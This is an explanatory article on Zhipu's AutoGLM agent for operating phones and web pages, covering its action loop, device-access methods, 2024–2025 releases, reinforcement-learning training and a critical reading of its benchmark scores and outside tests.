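# AutoGLM: Zhipu's agent for operating phones and web pages, 2024–2025

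## What AutoGLM is and how it operates a phone or web page

AutoGLM is a software agent that operates a phone or web browser for a user. The user types or speaks a request, such as ordering a coffee, and AutoGLM taps, types and scrolls through the relevant app until it finishes or needs help. The Beijing company Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM family of language models, makes AutoGLM. Mo and Goh (2025) report in *China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race* that a Tsinghua University laboratory spun off the company in 2019. The company has called itself Z.ai abroad since July 2025, and its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut as Chinese Startup*.

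AutoGLM is a GUI agent, an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface, by looking at the screen and tapping or typing as a person would. The usual alternative is an assistant that calls an app's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the app's developer makes available to other programs. To order coffee through an API, the assistant sends the shop, drink and address to the delivery company's server and gets an order number back. This is quick and exact, but it works only where the company has published such a command and lets the assistant use it. A GUI agent doesn't need the company to provide a command, so in principle it can order any drink that a person can order in the app. But it has to go through a series of screens designed for people, with advertisements and pop-ups in between, and a mistake on any of them can spoil the order.

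Companies were automating on-screen tasks long before AutoGLM. In robotic process automation, a programmer writes a script for each task, and text-recognition software finds the buttons that the script refers to. *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the agent, argues that hand-written scripts cannot scale or carry over to new tasks. A large multimodal model (a language model that takes in images as well as text) is trained on enough interfaces to recognise a checkout button that nobody described to it in advance, and it can plan several screens ahead.

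### The launch in October 2024

Zhipu announced AutoGLM on 25 October 2024, alongside GLM-4-Voice, a model for spoken conversation. The paper is dated 28 October. King of Computer Media's *No hands needed! Chinese AI companies launch a service that lets you* (2024), a report from the day after the announcement, described demonstrations in which the agent liked and commented on a boss's post on the messaging app WeChat, gave a restaurant five stars on a review app, and shopped on Taobao. The project page of Liu and colleagues has more recordings, shown at real speed, of the agent using English-language apps. In one, the task is to write an email in Gmail and schedule it for 8 a.m. on 30 October. In another, it is to put two pairs of women's running shoes in a cart on Temu. Zhipu chose all of these examples, so they show that the agent could do such tasks at least once, but not how often it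 could do them.

The public could use less of AutoGLM than the videos might suggest. The browser plugin for Qingyan, Zhipu's chatbot app, offered some of the web functions, and anyone could install it from the Chrome and Edge stores. The phone version ran only on Android and was limited to people who applied through a form and received an invitation. King of Computer Media found no information on when a general release would follow.

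Zhipu has presented AutoGLM as a world first more than once. It has said that the industry regarded the October 2024 version as the first AI agent with true phone-use abilities, and a similar phrase appears in TechNode's *Zhipu AI open-sources AutoGLM, an AI agent model capable of full phone* (2025). When version 2.0 came out, Xu (2025) instead called that version the world's first mobile agent in *China’s Zhipu Unveils World’s First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants*. The 2.0 claim is the easiest to dismiss, since Zhipu's own testers had by then been using a phone agent for ten months.

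Zhipu was not the first company to release a general agent that works from the screen. On 22 October 2024, three days before Zhipu announced AutoGLM, the American company Anthropic released a function called computer use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), developers could direct its Claude model to look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. The function was in public beta through Anthropic's API, and Anthropic called it experimental and error-prone. It worked on the same principle as AutoGLM, as King of Computer Media remarked at the time, but Claude operated a computer and AutoGLM a phone.

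AutoGLM was not the first phone-operating agent in research. The AutoGLM paper by Liu and colleagues cites AppAgent, a smartphone agent from December 2023, and compares AutoGLM on Android tasks with two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were evidently able to attempt them. Zhipu may well have been the first company to offer such an agent to ordinary users, though only through an invitation-only test, which limits the significance of that first.

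### One order, step by step

In the paper's phone demonstration, AutoGLM receives the instruction "Order a hot coconut latte from Luckin Coffee with half sugar" and orders the drink from Luckin, a Chinese coffee chain, through the Chinese delivery app Meituan. The agent works in a loop, and the clearest account of it is in the documentation for *Open-AutoGLM*, the version whose code Zhipu published in December 2025.

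Each turn of the loop begins with a screenshot. The software sends it, with the user's request, to a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model generates a short line of reasoning and then a single action in a fixed format. Ordinary program code carries out the action on the phone and takes the next screenshot. The documentation gives the example of a search for earphones on eBay. On the first turn, the reasoning is that the phone is on its home screen and eBay has to be opened first, so the action is Launch, with the app's name. On the next turn, eBay is open and the search box needs a tap, so the action is Tap, with the screen coordinates 499 and 182.

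The latte takes more turns. In the same vocabulary, a run would go roughly like this:

1. The screenshot shows the phone's home screen. The model chooses Launch, with Meituan as the app.
2. Meituan's front page appears, perhaps behind an advertisement. The model taps the button that closes it, and the next screenshot shows whether the tap worked.
3. The model taps the search box, types the name of the coffee chain and taps a nearby branch in the results.
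4. It swipes down the menu until the coconut latte comes into view, and taps it.
5. On the options page it taps "hot" and "half sugar". An agent that skips this step still ends up with a latte, only the wrong one.
6. It taps through to the checkout, where the user has to approve the payment.

The agent gets a new screenshot after every action, so if the advertisement is still there, the model can try again or go back. Liu and colleagues call this error recovery and consider it crucial for any agent that people will use. A recorded macro cannot recover this way because it replays its taps whether or not the page has loaded.

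To pick a target on the screen, the 2024 system used a planner that described the element in words, for example as "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right", and a separate grounder that turned the description into coordinates. In Open-AutoGLM's sample output, the coordinates appear directly in the action.

The loop can end in several ways. The model may judge the task complete and report what it did. It may also stop to clarify the request. King of Computer Media reported that when a user asked for an Americano, AutoGLM asked which of two nearby shops to use and whether a regular Americano would do. At a login page or a request for a verification code, the agent returns control to the user, a step that Zhipu calls takeover. It also stops at payment. In Xu's account, version 2.0 takes an order of 20 bubble teas, with a discount coupon applied, as far as the final payment page, where the user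 presses the confirm button. Open-AutoGLM also has a default limit of 100 steps per task to prevent endless loops.

On a web page the procedure is the same, with clicks in place of taps. The paper's example is a booking on OpenTable, a restaurant reservation site. The user asks for a table at Megan's Kitchen at 7:30 p.m. on 23 October 2024, for "my parents and I". The form requires a number, so the model has to work out that the party is three. An assistant using an API would have to make the same inference, but a GUI agent must also find the right field, date and time slot on a page whose layout may change at any time.

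The list of actions is short. *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, Zhipu's documentation for the model that handles both English and Chinese, has the same ten as Open-AutoGLM:

| Action | Effect on the phone |
|---|---|
| Launch | Opens an app |
| Tap | Touches a point on the screen |
| Double Tap | Touches a point twice |
| Long Press | Holds a point down |
| Swipe | Scrolls or drags across the screen |
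| Type | Enters text |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| Home | Returns to the home screen |
| Wait | Gives a page time to load |
| Take_over | Asks the user to act, for example to log in |

There is no separate action for buying, sending or deleting. Paying for a coffee and opening a menu are both a Tap and differ only in what the button does, so a person or a program has to recognise which taps are sensitive. Before a sensitive operation, Open-AutoGLM describes what it is about to do and waits for the user to answer yes or no.

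### Three ways into a phone

The loop requires a picture of the phone's screen and a way to touch it. Android does not give an ordinary app either one outside the app's own window. Versions of AutoGLM have got around this restriction in three ways, which differ in what the agent can reach and whose device it operates.

The Android app of October 2024 used an accessibility service. Google's developer guide, *Create an accessibility service*, defines this as an app that assists people who have disabilities or temporarily cannot fully use their device. Such a service runs in the background, inspects the screen and acts in other apps for the user. Screen readers for blind people are one example. AutoGLM used the same access to see what the user would see on their own phone and operate apps they were already logged in to, with their real contacts, saved addresses and order history. Liu and colleagues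 tested AutoGLM on Chinese apps using physical phones with this kind of access because they wanted conditions close to everyday use.

With AutoGLM 2.0, in August 2025, Zhipu moved the agent off the user's device and onto a cloud phone, a virtual phone that runs on a company's servers. The agent sees that phone's screen and operates the apps installed on it, but it can't reach photos and messages stored only on the user's handset. A cloud phone starts without the user's accounts, so a user who wants to order coffee through Meituan has to log in to Meituan there first. Orders placed through that account are real purchases, charged at the usual price. The product also has cloud computers for work on websites. The AI Agent Index's *AutoGLM*, an entry in an MIT-hosted catalogue of AI agents, says that users of these computers can take over the remote screen to type in a password, and can pause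 or stop the agent at any time.

Open-AutoGLM again operates the user's own phone, but controls it from a computer through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that sends commands to a connected device. The agent's code runs on the computer, fetches screenshots from the phone and sends back taps and text. It can see whatever is on the display, except that payment, password and banking pages usually come out as a black image, and the agent then asks the user to take over. It can operate any app that the user could, although Zhipu supports only about 50 on Android. ADB itself can do more than the ten actions. As Android Developers' *Android Debug Bridge (adb)* explains, it can install apps and gives access to a Unix shell, a command line on the device.

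This route requires more setup than the other two. The phone needs Android 7.0 or later. The user has to turn on developer mode by tapping the build number in the settings up to ten times, then allow USB debugging and install a keyboard app that the agent uses to enter text. After that, a WiFi connection can replace the cable. Phones that run Huawei's HarmonyOS connect through a similar tool called HDC. The user can either send the screenshots to a hosted service that runs the model, or run the model on their own computer if it has a graphics card with about 24 gigabytes of memory.

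### The four releases

Sources disagree on some of the dates. The AI Agent Index dates the second release to 22 March 2025 and AutoGLM 2.0 to 10 September. But Mo and Goh report that the second launch took place at an event in Beijing on 31 March, and TechNode's *Zhipu AI launches free AI agent as China's tech race heats up* (2025) gives the same date. Xu's article of 21 August reports that 2.0 launched the day before, and the index itself dates the web and iPhone versions to August. The project page dates the open-source release to 8 December, one day before TechNode's report.

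- **25 October 2024:** AutoGLM, as a public browser plugin and an Android app for invited testers.
- **31 March 2025:** AutoGLM Rumination, a free agent that researches a question on the web and writes a report.
- **20 August 2025:** AutoGLM 2.0, which works on cloud phones and cloud computers.
- **8 December 2025:** Open-AutoGLM, the code of a phone agent together with a downloadable model, AutoGLM-Phone-9B.

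## Zhipu's benchmark results and the training behind them

Most of the results for AutoGLM come from three papers by researchers at Zhipu and Tsinghua University: the AutoGLM paper of 2024 and two from 2025, one on phones and one on desktop computers. All three report success rates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks judged in a fixed way. A success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes in full, so if a task asks for a latte with half sugar, ordering one with full sugar counts as a failure.

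### Separating the planner from the grounder

In 2024, language models were better at planning actions on a screen than at locating the right element. Liu and colleagues attribute most errors on existing benchmarks to choosing the wrong element. A single model that does both tasks has to produce an instruction such as "click at 823, 684", so it may correctly plan to submit a completed form but give coordinates that miss the button.

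In AutoGLM, the planner only has to name an element, such as the "Submit" button, and the grounder finds its coordinates. Zhipu could therefore improve each module without affecting the other. Training data for the grounder is also easy to collect, because software can record screens and the positions of their elements without anyone carrying out a task.

Liu and colleagues tested separating planning from grounding on VAB-WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites, using OpenAI's models as planners and Zhipu's grounder. The success rate of gpt-4-vision-preview rose from 18.8% to 36.4%. GPT-4o gained less, rising from 18.2% to 27.3% with screenshots and from 14.3% to 18.1% with text. Because the experiment both split the work and added a model that Zhipu had trained for half of it, some of the gain may come from the grounder's training rather than the split.

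### WebRL and the shortage of tasks

A good grounder doesn't help if the planner picks the wrong step. Zhipu could not retrain OpenAI's planners, so it trained its own with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted according to whether it succeeds.

Training began with imitation of about 1,000 demonstrations, which brought GLM-4-9B, a Zhipu model with nine billion parameters, to 22.4% on VAB-WebArena-Lite (37 tasks). Liu and colleagues see a basic weakness in imitation, which is that demonstrations usually contain no mistakes, so a model that copies them never learns to recover from one. By this point they had also run out of demonstrations and tasks.

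WebRL is a training method that makes new tasks out of the agent's failures. After the agent attempts a batch of tasks, WebRL rewrites the instructions for those the agent failed to complete, making some simpler and others more complicated. For example, if the agent could not find the cheapest kettle in a shop and post a review of it, an easier version might ask it only to find the cheapest kettle. A second model, the critic, filters the rewritten tasks, and the ones that pass go into the next round of training.

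Training on a changing set of tasks can make a model worse at what it already does well. To prevent this, WebRL limits how much each update can change the model and mixes in earlier experience, selected by the model's own confidence. Liu and colleagues report that steady improvement depended on both measures.

### The four tests of 2024

| Test | Tasks | AutoGLM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAB-WebArena-Lite (simulated websites) | 165 | 55.2% (91 tasks) | 18.2% (30 tasks) |
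| OpenTable (live booking site) | 200 | 96.2% (about 192) | 62.6% |
| AndroidLab (nine Android apps) | 138 | 36.2% (50 tasks) | 31.2% (43 tasks) |
| Common tasks in seven Chinese apps | not stated | 89.7% | no score given |

AutoGLM beat GPT-4o by 61 tasks on VAB-WebArena-Lite, a lead far too large to be due to chance. But Zhipu had trained AutoGLM in that environment, while GPT-4o had no such training and ran without Zhipu's grounder. AutoGLM's lead over gpt-4-vision-preview with the grounder was 31 tasks, which is still a good result for the trained planner. With a second attempt at each task, AutoGLM's score rose to 59.1%.

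On OpenTable, Liu and colleagues compared AutoGLM with Agent Q, an earlier web agent that had scored 81.7% on restaurant bookings. Agent Q's developers had not disclosed their test set, so Zhipu's team created 200 bookings based on the one example in the Agent Q paper, ran them on the real site and had people judge the results. AutoGLM scored 96.2%, but its bookings differed from Agent Q's, and it is unknown whether they were easier. The score must also involve some averaging or exclusion, because 96.2% of 200 is not a whole number. Zhipu had also trained AutoGLM on this site. The result shows that the agent could fill in one kind of form on one live website very reliably.

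AutoGLM's least flattering result is on AndroidLab, whose tasks use the Android system and English-language apps that work offline. It beat GPT-4o there by seven tasks out of 138, a gap that could be due to chance. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran several models four times each on a similar set of 116 Android tasks, under identical settings. One model's score varied by 5.2 percentage points, slightly more than AutoGLM's 5.0-point lead on AndroidLab. Several of AutoGLM's authors had also created AndroidLab, so they probably didn't choose it to flatter their agent.

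The 89.7% comes from the test on physical phones, the closest of the four to what Zhipu was offering its users. The test covered WeChat, Meituan, Taobao, the review app Dianping, the map app Amap, the social network Xiaohongshu and the rail-ticket app 12306. People watched each complete run and marked it as a success, a partial success or a failure. The paper's examples range from checking the delivery status of a shirt, which takes a few taps, to finding, bookmarking and summarising the most-liked travel guide to a resort, which takes many more. Zhipu chose the apps and wrote the requests, and it gives no other agent's score on them.

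AutoGLM completed 36.2% of AndroidLab tasks and 89.7% of Zhipu's own set of requests, so the scores evidently depend most on the choice of tasks. Later results on Chinese apps support this. On *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which covers nine Chinese apps, the best general models, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, both scored 60.07%. Gemini-3-Pro completed 81.25% of the WeChat tasks but only 24.14% of the Xiaohongshu tasks. Zhipu's requests were probably easier, since an agent from 2024 is unlikely to have been better at Chinese apps than these models. The 89.7% is best read as a success rate on everyday errands that Zhipu chose.

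### MobileRL: rewarding short solutions and replaying hard ones

In *MobileRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to phone agents. Their best model, MobileRL-9B, scored 80.2% (93 tasks) on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps, and 53.6% (74 tasks) on AndroidLab. The best earlier scores in their comparison were 64.2% and 41.2%.

Zhipu trained the model in three stages. The model first learned to imitate demonstrations that contained only actions, then a smaller set with written reasoning before each action. Finally, it learned by trial and error on simulated phones, with more than 1,000 running at once.

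| MobileRL-9B after each stage | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (GLM-4.1V-9B-Base) | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| Demonstrations without reasoning | 48.1% | 42.7% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 66.2% | 45.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 53.6% |

Demonstrations account for 58.5 of the 72.5 points gained on AndroidWorld and 34.9 of the 43.5 gained on AndroidLab, even though the paper's title refers to reinforcement learning.

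The practice stage builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task 16 times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in above-average attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in below-average ones. MobileRL addresses three problems that GRPO has on phones.

One is that successful attempts can ramble. If every success earns the same reward, long runs contribute more steps to the training than short ones, and the model drifts towards long solutions. MobileRL therefore reduces the reward for a success that took more steps than necessary:

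reward = r × (1 − α × (T − T_min) / T)

Here r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, T is the number of steps in the attempt, and T_min is the number in the shortest successful attempt at that task. The setting α controls how much extra steps reduce the reward, and Xu and colleagues set it to 1. If the shortest successful run takes 10 steps, it earns the full reward of 1. A successful run of 16 steps earns 1 − 6/16, or 0.625, and one of 20 steps earns 0.5. A run that gives up after three steps earns 0, so the model can't raise its reward by stopping early.

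Another problem is that successes on hard tasks are rare, and ordinary GRPO trains on each one only once. MobileRL stores the attempts that stood out most from their group and trains on them again. To measure how much an attempt stands out, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the length adjustment, the only success in 16 attempts scores nearly 4, so MobileRL stores it. A success in a group where 15 of the 16 succeeded scores about 0.25 and usually isn't stored.

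If all 16 attempts at a task fail, no attempt is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from simulation that takes a lot of computing. When a task produces only failures through two consecutive passes over the training set, MobileRL draws it less often for the next three passes. The task's sampling weight is e^−f, where f is the number of failed passes in a row, so after two it is about 0.14. After those three passes, MobileRL drops the task permanently.

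Xu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time from a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model, which scored 71.1% on AndroidWorld with all of them. It scored 63.6% without the replay of hard successes, 64.8% without the dropping of hopeless tasks, and 69.1% without the length adjustment, which mainly reduces the number of steps the agent takes. Dropping hopeless tasks mainly speeds up training. When those tasks were kept, rewards were still rising at the end of the 100-step training budget, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

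MobileRL-9B scored 80.2% on AndroidWorld after training on the same kinds of task in the same apps, and this training may not help much elsewhere. The benchmark can generate many versions of each task by changing details such as a name or the phone's initial state. Xu and colleagues drew 2,000 training tasks from these variants and removed any that exactly matched a test task. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a range of agents completed on average 49.2% of a set of to-do-list tasks in the app that AndroidWorld uses. On the same tasks in five other to-do apps, the averages were between 30.8% and 43.2%.

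AndroidLab is better evidence of general skill, because reinforcement learning on AndroidWorld tasks alone raised the nine-billion-parameter model's AndroidLab score from 45.0% to 53.6%. However, Xu and colleagues also tried training on a mixture of tasks from both benchmarks, and they report whichever version of each model scored better, which slightly inflates the published numbers. On a third benchmark, AndroidControl, which checks single actions against recorded ones, reinforcement learning lowered the model's score on high-level instructions from 77.5% to 73.9%.

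The paper does not show that AutoGLM's users received MobileRL-9B, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. MobileRL-9B takes a screenshot and a structured list of the elements on the screen, and it outputs the rectangle around its target, whereas the model in Open-AutoGLM takes a screenshot and outputs a point. Both have nine billion parameters, and Zhipu may well have trained them in similar ways, but MobileRL-9B's scores can't be assumed to apply to the Open-AutoGLM model.

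### ComputerRL: program commands alongside the mouse

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoGLM-OS, an agent for desktop computers that can click and type but can also call commands written for particular applications. For example, it can fill a spreadsheet column with one command, where a person would click through dozens of cells.

Most desktop applications don't come with a convenient set of such commands, so Lai and colleagues had a language model write them. A user supplies example tasks for an application. The model works out which functions the tasks require, writes the code, and tests it until it runs and gives correct results. With GPT-4o as the agent, adding these commands raised the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, from 11.2% to 26.2%. In office applications, the rate rose from 6.2% to 27.9%.

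The training again starts with imitating successful runs by several other companies' models and continues with reinforcement learning. After a few hundred steps, the agent stops trying anything new. Lai and colleagues then pause the reinforcement learning, train the model on a varied selection of its own past successes, and resume, a method they call Entropulse. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, the first round of reinforcement learning reached 42.0%. Training on past successes left the score about level, at 41.5%, and the second round of reinforcement learning raised it to 45.8%.

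AutoGLM-OS scored 48.9% on OSWorld, completing about 180 tasks, ahead of OpenAI's computer-using agent at 42.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 30.7%. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, it scored 48.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9%, which narrowed its lead over Claude from 18 points to four. Both the training and the extra commands contributed to AutoGLM-OS's result, and the experiment with GPT-4o suggests that the commands matter a lot.

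Lai and colleagues write that Zhipu adopted the algorithm and framework in building AutoGLM. Still, the OSWorld score has little bearing on whether AutoGLM can order a coffee. Anyone can write commands for Ubuntu's office programs, but Meituan and WeChat don't allow this, so on a phone the agent has to tap the screen.

### Scores from outside Zhipu

SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that ranks AI models, included Open-AutoGLM in a June 2026 test of six phone agents. Sina's article on the results, *AI手机智能体实测成绩单出炉* (2026), gives the model's size as nine billion parameters, which fits AutoGLM-Phone-9B. All six agents worked from screenshots and controlled the phone through ADB. An agent from the phone maker ZTE came first with 91.29 points, using a model three times the size of Open-AutoGLM's. Open-AutoGLM came second, about 18 points behind.

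These points are not success rates, since another agent received 53.85 points on a task that it failed. The scoring evidently gives credit for correct steps along the way. Sina reports that Open-AutoGLM and the two other agents in the middle of the ranking completed 56% to 60% of tasks. The other two completed 56% and 59%, which leaves about 60% for Open-AutoGLM, compared with 93% for ZTE's agent. Open-AutoGLM was weakest on tasks that cross from one app to another, with 65.69 points. One such task was to find the nearest branch of a restaurant chain in Amap, start navigation, and then share a live location with a WeChat group. The article favours ZTE throughout, but its figures for Open-AutoGLM are plausible, and 60% on a test weighted towards hard tasks is a more useful guide to the released model than the 89.7% of 2024.

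*PhoneCLI* (Jiang, Xu and Huang, 2026) also reports an AndroidLab score of 47.7% for AutoGLM-Phone, or about 66 of the 138 tasks. That is the highest score in its table among models that specialise in operating screens, and well above the 2024 system's 36.2%. The measurement may not be independent, because the paper does not state who ran the test and several other figures in the table match ones that Zhipu's researchers had already published. For instance, the 46.8% listed for "AutoGLM-Mobile" equals the score Xu and colleagues give for MobileRL-9B with compressed screenshots.

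General-purpose models have since outperformed AutoGLM-Phone. In the same comparison, from September 2026, the Chinese model Kimi-K3 solved 68.8% of AndroidLab's tasks without phone-specific training, and 69.6% with PhoneCLI, a tool that maps an app's screens in advance and replays the route to the right one. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as AutoGLM-Phone, so Zhipu's model still does well for one that runs on a single graphics card.

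AndroidWorld scores in late 2026 vary by source. The developers of FinalRun report 97.4% for their agent, but it scored 71.6% when Lim and colleagues ran it in October 2026. They used Gemini Flash 3.0 as the underlying model, which may explain part of the drop. In their reruns, Qwen3.8-27B fell from a reported 81.9% to 54.3%, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost less than three points. The best score was 81.9%, by MobileRun, another agent built on Gemini Flash 3.0. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports 71.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, working through typed commands instead of the screen.

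MobileRL-9B's 80.2% would still be close to the top of that list a year later, even though the model is small. But Lim and colleagues did not rerun it, and they found drops in other developers' scores, so a rerun might also put MobileRL-9B below 80.2%.

They also measured error recovery, which none of Zhipu's success rates isolates, by having agents take over tasks just after a mistake and finish them. On a set of 80 tasks, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 56% from a clean start and 40% from the point of error, while MobileRun completed 79% and 68%. Zhipu's researchers gave error recovery as one reason for turning to reinforcement learning in 2024, but a benchmark that starts every task from a fresh home screen tests it only when the agent happens to make a mistake.

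## What the 2025 releases did: Rumination, AutoGLM 2.0 and Open-AutoGLM

The agents Zhipu released in 2025 had to work on requests that users wrote themselves, on live websites and in ordinary apps. Outsiders tried Rumination within days of its launch, and SuperCLUE later tested Open-AutoGLM. Press reports on AutoGLM 2.0 mostly repeat Zhipu's own descriptions, so less is known about how well it worked.

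### Rumination: deep research in a browser

Zhipu launched AutoGLM Rumination on 31 March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The product combined AutoGLM's ability to operate a browser with what AI companies call deep research. A deep-research agent searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds, works out what is missing or contradictory, and searches again, often revising its plan, before writing a report. An ordinary chatbot with web access may answer from the results of only a search or two.

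One of Zhipu's sample requests was to compare AI development in Beijing and Hangzhou and include foreign examples of AI in city government. An agent might start with both cities' policies, find company counts only for Beijing, and then search for Hangzhou's. If the two sources count companies differently, it has to find better sources or explain the difference in the report.

According to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches AutoGLM Rumination*, Rumination could also use sites that have no public API, such as the academic database CNKI, Xiaohongshu and WeChat public accounts, where organisations publish articles. It read these sites in a browser, as a person would, so it could find material that a search engine might miss, but it couldn't read paywalled articles unless the user had access.

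AutoGLM could already do short tasks of this kind. The 2024 recordings by Liu and colleagues include a search for recent journal articles on knowledge graphs and a summary of the most popular Xiaohongshu guides to Rome. Rumination was meant to visit many such pages to answer one question.

Zhipu called Rumination the world's first agent capable of both deep research and practical operations, according to Global Times' *Chinese start-up launches new AI agent amid sector’s ‘explosive growth’* (2025). That claim is hard to accept because Manus, an agent from another Chinese start-up, had appeared earlier the same month and could also gather information by operating a computer. Rumination had a clearer advantage in price, since it was free and Manus cost up to $199 a month, as Mo and Goh reported. Zhipu also described Rumination as more advanced than OpenAI's Deep Research, according to Caixin's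 *Chinese Startup Zhipu Takes Aim at OpenAI With Free AI Agent* (2025), but the launch reports cite no test that compared the two.

### The models behind Rumination and how Zhipu trained them

Pandaily lists four components. The base model is GLM-4-Air-0414, which has 32 billion parameters, and GLM-Z1-Air is a version trained to reason at length. GLM-Z1-Rumination adds searching and checking to the reasoning. The AutoGLM model operates the browser.

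Zhipu trained the Rumination model with reinforcement learning on whole research runs. In each run, the model searches while it reasons and then gives an answer, which the training system grades. According to Zhipu's documentation, *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), the system checks the model's answer against the correct one if it is known, and grades answers to open-ended questions with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A rubric for the city comparison might require figures for both Beijing and Hangzhou. Because the grade applies to the whole run, the model can learn which searches tend to lead to good answers without anyone labelling each search.

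With this method, the model learns only what the grading rewards. If the rubric does not check whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, training will do little to make the citations accurate. Zhipu's description doesn't include the rubrics.

On 14 April 2025, Zhipu released the Rumination model for anyone to download. The release consisted of language models and left out the part that operates a browser, although Global Times had reported that AutoGLM itself would become open source that day. The model card, *GLM-4-Z1-Rumination-32B-0414*, lists four commands: search, which runs a query; click, which opens a numbered search result; open, which opens a given web address; and finish, which ends the research so that the model can write its report.

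Developers have to connect the model to their own search engine. Zhipu's sample code allows 35 turns, and if the model hasn't issued the "finish" command by then, the program returns no report. With these commands alone, the model can't fill in a form or scroll through Xiaohongshu, so the download reproduces the product's research function but not AutoGLM's ability to operate web pages.

### The comparison with DeepSeek's R1

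At the launch, Zhipu claimed that GLM-Z1-Air matched R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while running up to eight times faster and using one-thirtieth of the computing resources. Neither Mo and Goh nor Global Times cites an outside measurement. TechNode wrote "Independent verification is pending" after reporting a different claim, that Zhipu's GLM4 model beat GPT-4 on some benchmarks.

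Reports also differ on what the one-thirtieth figure refers to. *Evaluation of AutoGLM*, from the technology blog Nightwalker Tech, gives it as a cost. If the figure is a price, it partly reflects what Zhipu chose to charge, so it is weaker evidence of efficiency.

Zhipu did publish a comparison with R1 on questions that require searching, but it used GLM-4-32B-0414, a related model without the extra reasoning training. All the models had simple search and click tools, and Zhipu averaged three runs on nearly 500 questions from each test. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Zhipu's model scored 88.1 and R1 scored 83.9. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page, they scored 63.8 and 63.1, effectively a tie. These results make it plausible that a 32-billion-parameter model could match R1 at looking things up, but they provide no evidence on speed or computing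 resources.

### What Rumination did when people tried it

In one demonstration, Pandaily reports, Rumination browsed for several minutes and then produced a report on the Zhongguancun Forum's announcements, discussions and agreements. The task suits such an agent because the material is recent and spread over many pages, but completing the report doesn't mean it was accurate.

Zhipu's commercial example was a Xiaohongshu account. According to a digest on Caixin's page, which Caixin labels as AI-generated, the agent helped with a campaign there that quickly gained followers. The first commercial payment, 500 yuan (about $69), reportedly came on 30 March, the day before the launch. The digest omits the follower count and how much of the work people did, so the payment is weak evidence that the agent could run an account by itself.

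The first outside tests had mixed results. King of Computer Media's *China’s Zhipu Qingyan AI Agent “AutoGLM Thinking” makes its debut* (2025), published two days after the launch, describes the Chrome extension. When the editor asked for recent articles about ChatGPT on the outlet's website, the agent went to the site and searched for "ChatGPT". It could also summarise several chosen articles together. To book a hotel, it could search booking sites, enter the dates, pick a hotel and continue to the payment page, where the user took over.

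The agent crashed partway through when the editor asked it to find hotels by reviews and price. A booking with known dates and a known destination mostly involves filling in a form, like the OpenTable reservations on which AutoGLM had scored 96.2%. Comparing hotels involves opening several pages, remembering their contents and weighing the options, which offers many more chances to fail. King of Computer Media called the agent very slow and prone to crashing, and advised users to start over if it stayed on one step for too long. The extension also left no record of its actions in the user's Qingyan history, so they would have been hard to check afterwards.

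Nightwalker Tech got worse results in three tests. In the first, the desktop app wrote an answer without using the browser. In the second, the Chrome extension opened the browser but stopped before completing the task. In the third, the desktop app visited and read websites but produced a course outline instead of the automated workflow the tester wanted.

Nightwalker Tech acknowledged that its testing method might be to blame, and a handful of attempts by two outlets can't establish a success rate. Still, both outlets saw the agent stop in the middle of a task, and only one saw it complete anything as asked. The same review reports that Rumination runs for up to 54 steps without interruption and takes 5 to 30 minutes on a complex task. A user could therefore wait a long time before learning that a run had failed.

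### AutoGLM 2.0: a second phone in the cloud

In April 2025, TechNode reported that Rumination would get a "virtual machine", a simulated computer, within weeks. Zhipu then built AutoGLM 2.0, launched on 20 August, around such machines, with each task running on a cloud phone or cloud computer.

AutoGLM 2.0 ran away from the user's device mainly because an agent that operates the user's own phone needs its screen. While it orders lunch, the user can't read messages or take photos without interfering. *From Mobile Phones to AI Assistants* (Gong, 2025) explains that 2.0 left the device free, even for playing a game, while the agent worked. According to *Zhipu Unveils AI Agent Apps* (zhangxinyue, 2025), AutoGLM's technical lead, Liu Xiao, also wanted agents to keep working when their users were offline.

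The move also made an iPhone version possible. The first phone app depended on Android's accessibility service, but a cloud phone can receive instructions from any device with an internet connection. Version 2.0 came out for iPhones, Android phones and the web. It ran on two newer Zhipu models, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5V, the second of which can process images. Zhipu also offered the agent through an API so that makers of watches, glasses or home appliances could build it into their products.

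For example, in Xu's account of Zhipu's order for 20 cups of bubble tea, the user asks for the nearest shop and a discount coupon in a single voice command. The agent then gets past the advertisements, selects the drinks and sets the quantity. The user can do something else until it is time to confirm the payment.

The order doesn't specify a flavour, size or sugar level, and "nearest" has to mean nearest to the user, who may be far from the server running the cloud phone. The agent should ask, or use the delivery address and past orders in the user's account. Xu doesn't say how AutoGLM handles this. If it guesses, the final page is the user's last chance to notice a mistake in the order for 20 cups of tea.

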